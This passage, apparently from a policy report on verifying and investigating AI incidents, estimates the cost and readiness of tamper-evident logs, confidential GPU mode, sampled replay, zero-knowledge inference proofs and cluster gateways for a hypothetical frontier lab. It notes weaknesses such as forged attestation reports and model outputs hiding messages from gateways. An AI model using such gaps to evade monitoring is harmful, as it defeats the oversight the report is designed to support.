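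The person behind the 02:14 command could also use erasure to destroy evidence, by asking Lab A at 02:30 to delete the account's data, and Lab A might be glad to comply. Lab A could keep records of outside tool calls for a fixed period, even if the customer asks Lab A to delete them. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows exceptions to the right of erasure, for example where an organisation needs the data to establish or defend a legal claim. In the New York Times case, a court order overrode users' deletions for more than four months.

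### Whether a hash is personal data

If a commitment counts as personal data, Lab A may have to erase the commitment too. The GDPR treats information as personal if somebody could reasonably use it, alone or with other data, to identify a person. In a 2019 joint paper, the Spanish data protection authority and the European Data Protection Supervisor treated hashing mainly as pseudonymisation, which replaces an identity with a label but leaves the data personal. They said a hash could count as anonymous only if the organisation could show that the risk of identifying anyone was low enough.

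Whether a hash is personal data may depend on who holds it. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that pseudonymised data remains personal for an organisation that can connect it to people, but may not be personal for a recipient that has no reasonable means of doing so. On this reasoning, a salted commitment is personal data at Lab A as long as the lab has the salt and the text. A witness that receives only one hash for a minute's 694,000 records probably holds no personal data.

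The legal position is less certain after Lab A destroys the salt and text. In 2018 the French authority, CNIL, said of blockchains that destroying the material needed to open a commitment brings people closer to an effective right of erasure, but it did not call this equivalent to erasure. Reilly knows of no jurisdiction that has settled the question, and advises operators to keep fields likely to contain personal data out of the register. Lab A can't follow that advice fully, because a request log without any trace of the request would be of little use after an attack. It can still keep the individual commitments on its own servers and publish only the tree heads.

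### When only the customer has the text

Under zero-retention terms, Lab A may have only a cryptographic commitment to the 02:14 prompt, so the investigator has to get the prompt's text from the customer.

If a thief used a hospital's account, the hospital could supply the prompts and salts that its own systems saved, and the investigator could check them against Lab A's commitments. The hospital could withhold its unrelated conversations, because each has its own salt.

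A guilty customer will say it kept nothing. A domestic court can order a search of the customer's computers or penalise it for destroying evidence, but a customer in another country may be out of reach. Lab A could require customers whose agents use outside tools to keep the text and salts for six months, and could test this by asking them to open a few random records. A customer that failed the test would lose access to the tools. Lab A would not have to store the text itself, but an attacker who planned to use the account only once would have little to lose by ignoring the rule.

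## What it costs at frontier scale and how ready each technique is

A company with Lab A's traffic could probably keep a witnessed log, run its models in confidential mode and replay a small sample of its work for about 2% to 4% of what it spends on serving customers. Proving every answer with zero-knowledge proofs would cost many times the serving bill. Both estimates depend on the assumptions below.

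| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens handled | 10<sup>15</sup> a month | A round number. Google said in October 2025 that it was processing over 1.3 × 10<sup>15</sup> a month |
| Retention | Six months | The minimum in the EU's AI Act |
| Storage price | $0.02 per gigabyte per month | Assumed, close to the usual list price of standard cloud storage |
| Speed of one GPU | 2,000 tokens a second | Cankaya and colleagues' estimate for NVIDIA's Hopper chips |
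| Price of one GPU | $2 an hour | Assumed |
| Cost of one employee | $300,000 a year | Assumed |

At a billion requests a day, 10<sup>15</sup> tokens a month is about 33,000 tokens per request, counting input and output. That would be very long for a chat but is plausible for agents, which often resend the whole conversation at every step.

Excluding training, these figures imply that Lab A would need roughly 190,000 GPUs running at full speed, which would cost about $278 million a month. The actual cost would be higher if some GPUs sat idle, and lower if most of the tokens were input, which GPUs process faster than output.

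### Storing what the model read and wrote

Four bytes are more than enough to identify one token in a vocabulary of 200,000. At four bytes each, Lab A's tokens take up 4 petabytes a month. After six months, the log holds 24 petabytes and costs about $480,000 a month to store.

Storage costs much more if Lab A keeps the traffic exactly as it was sent. When a service streams a reply, it often sends each token in a separate message with an identifier, a timestamp and the model's name, which adds about 200 bytes. If every token were sent that way, six months of traffic would fill 1,200 petabytes and cost about $24 million a month to store. But customers' prompts arrive in one piece, without this overhead for each token. If only one token in ten were output, the average would fall to about 24 bytes per token and the cost to about $2.8 million a month.

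Lab A could avoid most of this by storing only the tokens and rebuilding the packaging when an investigator asks for it. The rebuilt messages would have to be identical to the originals, because a difference of even one bit would change their hashes. Sending several tokens in each message would also reduce the amount of packaging.

Cankaya and colleagues calculated a similar upper limit for their Secure Gateway Device, which hashes all the traffic at the edge of a cluster. They assumed 100,000 GPUs streaming one token per message for a year. The operator would have to store 1,260 petabytes, and the hard drives would cost about €22.5 million at early 2026 prices. They estimated this at under 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

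Their figure is far below Lab A's $24 million a month because it covers only a one-time purchase of bare drives. A 28-terabyte drive cost about €500, while renting the same space in the cloud at $0.02 per gigabyte costs $560 every month. A large operator would therefore buy its own drives. It would also need servers, electricity, replacements and at least one more copy, so the real cost is probably between the two estimates.

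The investigator only has to store hashes, but a 32-byte hash for every message would take up 200 petabytes a year for the same cluster. Hashing 100 messages together would reduce this to 2 petabytes, which would need about €36,000 of drives.

### Hashing and saving each record

Lab A would have to hash about 1.5 gigabytes a second if it stored only tokens, and about 76 gigabytes a second if it kept 200 bytes per token. Assuming a recent server core with built-in SHA-256 instructions can hash roughly 2 gigabytes a second (speeds vary with the processor and the length of the input), the lab would need one core in the first case and about 38 in the second, which is fewer than one large server has.

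A network tap could do the same work on a reprogrammable chip. Cankaya and colleagues cite a hashing circuit that handles 34 gigabits a second. Eighteen of these circuits would together keep up with the larger flow and use about a fifth of a chip that costs around $4,000.

Saving the records safely is harder. When Beshane's prototype waited for the disk to confirm each record, it was so slow that Lab A would need about 48 such logs running in parallel, and more at busy times. Lab A would probably need fewer in practice, because server drives with backup power can confirm writes much faster than the computer in that test.

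Maintaining the Merkle trees takes little time. The prototype built and signed a tree of 100,000 records in 97 milliseconds, so the billion records logged each day would take about 16 minutes of computing. Checking one inclusion proof took 4 microseconds.

Restarting after a crash could take longer, because the prototype checks and sorts every record. It needed almost a second for 100,000 records. If restart time grows in proportion to the number of records, a single log holding a full day's records would take about 2.7 hours to restart. Lab A would have to stop serving or run without a log during that time. If the same records were split across 48 logs restarting in parallel, the restart would take a little over three minutes.

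The budget allows 20 servers at an assumed $2,000 a month each for all this, or $40,000.

### Running models in confidential mode

Confidential mode probably adds the most overhead, and the amount depends heavily on the software. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same server with and without confidential mode. Well-configured systems lost about 1% to 3% of their throughput when serving models, while systems with standard settings lost 30% to 40%.

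Most of that difference comes from how the processor controls the GPU. Each instruction it sends takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, and generating one token can require nearly 200 instructions. In a synthetic test, confidential mode made a step take 2.41 times as long when the processor sent the instructions separately, but only 1.04 times as long when it sent them as one prepared bundle.

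If confidential mode reduced Lab A's throughput by 1% to 3%, the extra computing would cost $2.8 million to $8.6 million a month. A 30% loss would require 43% more GPUs to serve the same traffic, at about $119 million a month. Lab A can therefore afford confidential mode only if its engineers tune the system well.

They would have fewer tools for this, because NVIDIA turns off detailed timing and profiling in confidential mode to prevent leaks. Asad and Grunseid also found that a GPU left in a bad state by an earlier test could give misleading results. One early run showed a 16% loss for work that actually lost 2%.

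The low figure may not apply to the largest models. Asad and Grunseid tested one server with eight GPUs and didn't measure start-up, attestation or the encrypted traffic between servers that frontier models often need. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites earlier work in which confidential mode also slowed swapping models in and out of memory. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which may benefit from a low figure, but they describe their method in enough detail for others to repeat it.

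Training costs more to protect because the GPUs exchange much more data. Protection slowed training by about 10% to 13% on eight GPUs, which would add at least $10 million to every $100 million of Lab A's training bill.

### Replaying a sample

Replaying 0.1% of Lab A's work would take about 190 GPUs and cost roughly $280,000 a month. If three clusters each repeated every sampled calculation, as Cankaya proposes for rival states, the cost would be about $830,000 a month.

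A sample of 0.1% is a million requests a day, far more than auditors need to detect widespread cheating. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 checks a day would probably find at least one, at a cost of about $30 a day in GPU time. The replay cluster would cost more than that, because it needs enough GPUs to hold the model even if they sit idle most of the day.

Exact replay can also slow the original run, which has to be made repeatable. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found such a slowdown in training. Cankaya and colleagues cite DeepSeek's release of repeatable software for a large mixture-of-experts model, "with supposedly minimal performance overhead", but give no figure. The budget excludes this slowdown, which at 5% would exceed everything else in the total combined.

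### Zero-knowledge proofs

The largest model used in any of these proof systems is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Anthropic and several partners proved its output with FlashProve, a system they released in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), one H100 GPU can prove about 110 tokens a second. The GPU cost was 72 to 94 times that of running the model normally.

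At that speed, proving all of Lab A's tokens would take about 3.5 million H100s and cost $5 billion a month, or 18 times its computing bill. The benchmark's ratio is higher because it compares proving with reading a prompt, which is faster than writing a reply. Proving 0.1% of the tokens would cost about $5 million a month.

These figures assume that FlashProve could handle Lab A's requests, which it can't yet. It accepts at most 1,024 tokens, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), and the average Lab A request has 33,000. Its proofs are also for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers and always picks the most likely token.

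Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies written by the ordinary version matched the whole-number version's first choice at every position. Lab A would therefore have to serve customers the whole-number version or accept a looser test that allows tokens other than the first choice. The main benchmark checked only one generated token per request, although checking every token did not measurably change the speed.

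Each proof for a 1,024-token request takes about 19 megabytes, while the tokens take about 4 kilobytes. If Lab A attached a proof to each of its billion daily requests, it would produce almost 19 petabytes of proofs a day. Lab A would do better to store the tokens and create proofs only for the records an investigator challenges. The investigator could check each proof in about 17 seconds without a GPU.

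A second recent system, Sable, proves more about each reply but doesn't keep the weights secret. It checks every generated token, including random sampling, and has handled up to 16,384 tokens. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that a proof for a 32-billion-parameter model takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same whole-number model, and costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights. Lab A would produce that many within a week at 3,200 proofs a day.

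Sable's exactness also makes the model slightly worse. The whole-number version of the 32-billion-parameter model had the same most likely token as the ordinary version at 86.3% of positions. Two other models lost less than two percentage points on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. Customers might accept that for a regulated service, but probably not for a lab's best product.

Other researchers save computing time by proving only part of a calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports a run of Llama-2-70B in which the operator committed to all 163 pieces of a calculation but proved only five. The proofs took 1,259 seconds and the check took 46 seconds. But the run had a maximum context of only eight tokens, and calculating the answer in whole numbers took 97.4% of the total time, so the complete run must have taken at least 13 hours.

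*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a much faster method. The operator commits to the model's intermediate results, then reveals the results along a path through the network and the weights involved. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full proof with zkLLM took 388 seconds. But the investigator has to assume that a different calculation would produce noticeably different results along the path, and Lab A has to disclose some of its weights.

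Proofs of training are further from practical use. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that proving the work for a single 512-token sample took 15.7 seconds for the smallest model tested and 130.6 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. A training run of 15 trillion tokens contains about 29 billion such samples. Proving them one after another at 130.6 seconds each would take about 120,000 years, so an investigator could request proofs for only a tiny fraction of them.

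### Building the network gateway

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of the gateway to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with parts costing less than salaries. Five engineers for six months would come to $750,000 at the assumed rate. A small demonstration would need only one AI server, the gateway and a server to check the results.

A full installation would cost more, mainly because it needs people to guard the building and to test the system by trying to break it. Cankaya and colleagues give no price for this. They argue that scaling up the hardware mostly means adding more of the same parts, and that physical security then becomes the main technical challenge.

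In a later paper, Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept the complete verification system only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors. Ideally, it would cost less than 1% as much. He also wants installation to take weeks or months, so he avoids designs that need new chips.

### The total

The table puts Lab A's monthly costs next to its computing bill of $278 million.

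| Item | Monthly cost | Share of the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Storing tokens for six months | $480,000 | 0.2% |
| Hashing, saving records and building trees | $40,000 | Under 0.1% |
| Confidential mode, well configured | $2.8 million to $8.6 million | 1.0% to 3.1% |
| Replaying 0.1% of requests on one to three clusters | $280,000 to $830,000 | 0.1% to 0.3% |
| Thirty employees (an assumption) | $750,000 | 0.3% |
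| **Total** | **$4.4 million to $10.7 million** | **1.6% to 3.9%** |
| Extra for keeping 200 bytes per token | $23.5 million | 8.5% |
| Extra for zero-knowledge proofs of 0.1% of tokens | $5 million | 1.8% |

The total is within Cankaya's 10% limit but above his ideal of 1%. The comparison is rough because his target is a share of the hardware's cost, and these are shares of a monthly rental bill. If Lab A also rented cloud storage for the packaging around every token, the total would rise to 10–12%.

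Without confidential mode, the same programme would cost well under 1%. The basic log is so cheap that even a large error in the storage price would hardly change the total. The total is much more sensitive to the cost figure for confidential mode, which comes from tests on a single server.

Some techniques also make customers wait. In Beshane's tests, confirming each record on disk added some milliseconds. The gateway would hold packets for roughly 10 to 100 milliseconds, while a model takes about 30 milliseconds to write a token.

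Waiting for witnesses could slow agents much more. If Lab A sent witnesses a tree head once a minute, a command that needed a countersigned record would wait about 30 seconds on average. An agent that sent 100 such commands one after another would spend about 50 minutes waiting. Lab A could send a tree head every few seconds, or require the wait only for dangerous tools.

### Costs that hardware prices leave out

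The figure of thirty employees is a guess, and most of them would do work that a hardware budget doesn't include. Engineers have to connect the recorder to every service and keep it working as the services change. Each new version of the attested software needs a reproducible build, a review and an entry in the public list.

Key management takes little equipment but a lot of care. A separate 32-byte secret for each record would take up only about 5.8 terabytes over six months. But Lab A has to keep those secrets safe and be able to destroy any one of them on request, along with every backup of it.

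The log also creates a security risk, because thieves would want 24 petabytes of customers' text. As an invented example, suppose a major leak would cost Lab A $1 billion, and keeping the text raises the yearly chance of one by one percentage point. The expected loss is then $10 million a year, or about $830,000 a month, which is more than the cost of storing the text. Because of this risk, Lab A should choose carefully what to keep and for how long.

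Lawyers have to decide which queries Lab A may answer, in which country, and whether it has to tell the customer. Most of this work would be routine, but one dispute could take much longer than all the rest. For example, OpenAI and the newspapers were still arguing over a sample of chats more than a year after the first order to preserve them.

Analysing the records after an incident can cost as much as storing them. The credits OpenAI gave the METR and Redwood investigators were worth about $300 per transcript. Cankaya expects auditors to screen millions of jobs a day, partly with AI agents. At $300 each, screening a million jobs a day would cost $300 million a day, which is more than Lab A's monthly computing bill. Routine screening therefore has to be far simpler than an investigation, and will miss things an investigation would find.

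### How ready each technique is

The ratings below describe the most advanced use of each technique in any field. Several techniques have worked for years outside AI, so the last column gives the main obstacle to using each one to investigate an AI incident.

| Technique | Rating | Evidence | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle-tree logs that outsiders check | In wide use | Web browsers rely on them for certificates | The public can't read an AI company's log, so somebody has to appoint the checkers |
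| Private matching of two lists | In wide use | Google's Password Checkup | Either side can submit a false list |
| AI services that prove which code they run | Deployed by some AI companies | Apple, Google, TikTok and WhatsApp offer them | Whoever owns the machine can forge reports with cheap equipment |
| Witnesses who countersign a log | Demonstrated | Sigsum requires them for software releases | AI companies and investigators have to agree on the witnesses |
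| Opening single fields of a record | Demonstrated | The EU chose a format for its digital identity wallets | Request logs have no agreed format |
| Agreed searches inside an enclave | Demonstrated | OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran one | A suspect can't host the machine |
| Replaying logged answers | Demonstrated | Karvonen and colleagues tested open models and public services | Investigators need the weights, the full prompt and the seed |
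| Tamper-evident recorders for agents | Prototype | Beshane's system, halo-record, Agent Flight Recorder and PunkGo | They miss whatever bypasses them, and most of the tests are their makers' own |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answers | Prototype | FlashProve handled a 400-billion-parameter model | High cost, short inputs and a whole-number version of the model |
| Public proof that officials followed a court order | Prototype | Researchers tested AUDIT on computers | Courts and agencies have to adopt it |
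| Proofs of a whole training run | Proposal | *zkLLMPoT* covers single samples on models of up to 13 billion parameters | Nobody has combined the parts or covered reinforcement learning |
| Gateways that hash all of a cluster's traffic | Proposal | A simulation by Cankaya and colleagues; stock exchanges use similar taps | The building needs guards, and model outputs can hide messages |
| Chip snapshots and compute accounting | Proposal | Designs by Shavit and by Baker and colleagues | Chip makers have to add firmware, and small jobs fit within the errors |

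Some of these ratings are too high because they rest on easier cases than Lab A's. A digital credential has a few dozen fields, while Lab A would add a billion records a day. The enclave search involved only willing partners, and the replay tests used models much smaller than a frontier lab's.

The rating for zero-knowledge proofs may change soonest. Infobae notes that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same Llama model. FlashProve takes about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens when it works in large batches. Sampled proofs like Song's might reduce proving time further.

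A faster prover would still need an operator willing to use it. Ticong writes that FlashProve's code is labeled an unmaintained research artifact and that Anthropic has announced no plans to add it to its commercial services. *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, a UA.News article that draws on TechCrunch's reporting, says that no other lab plans to adopt it.
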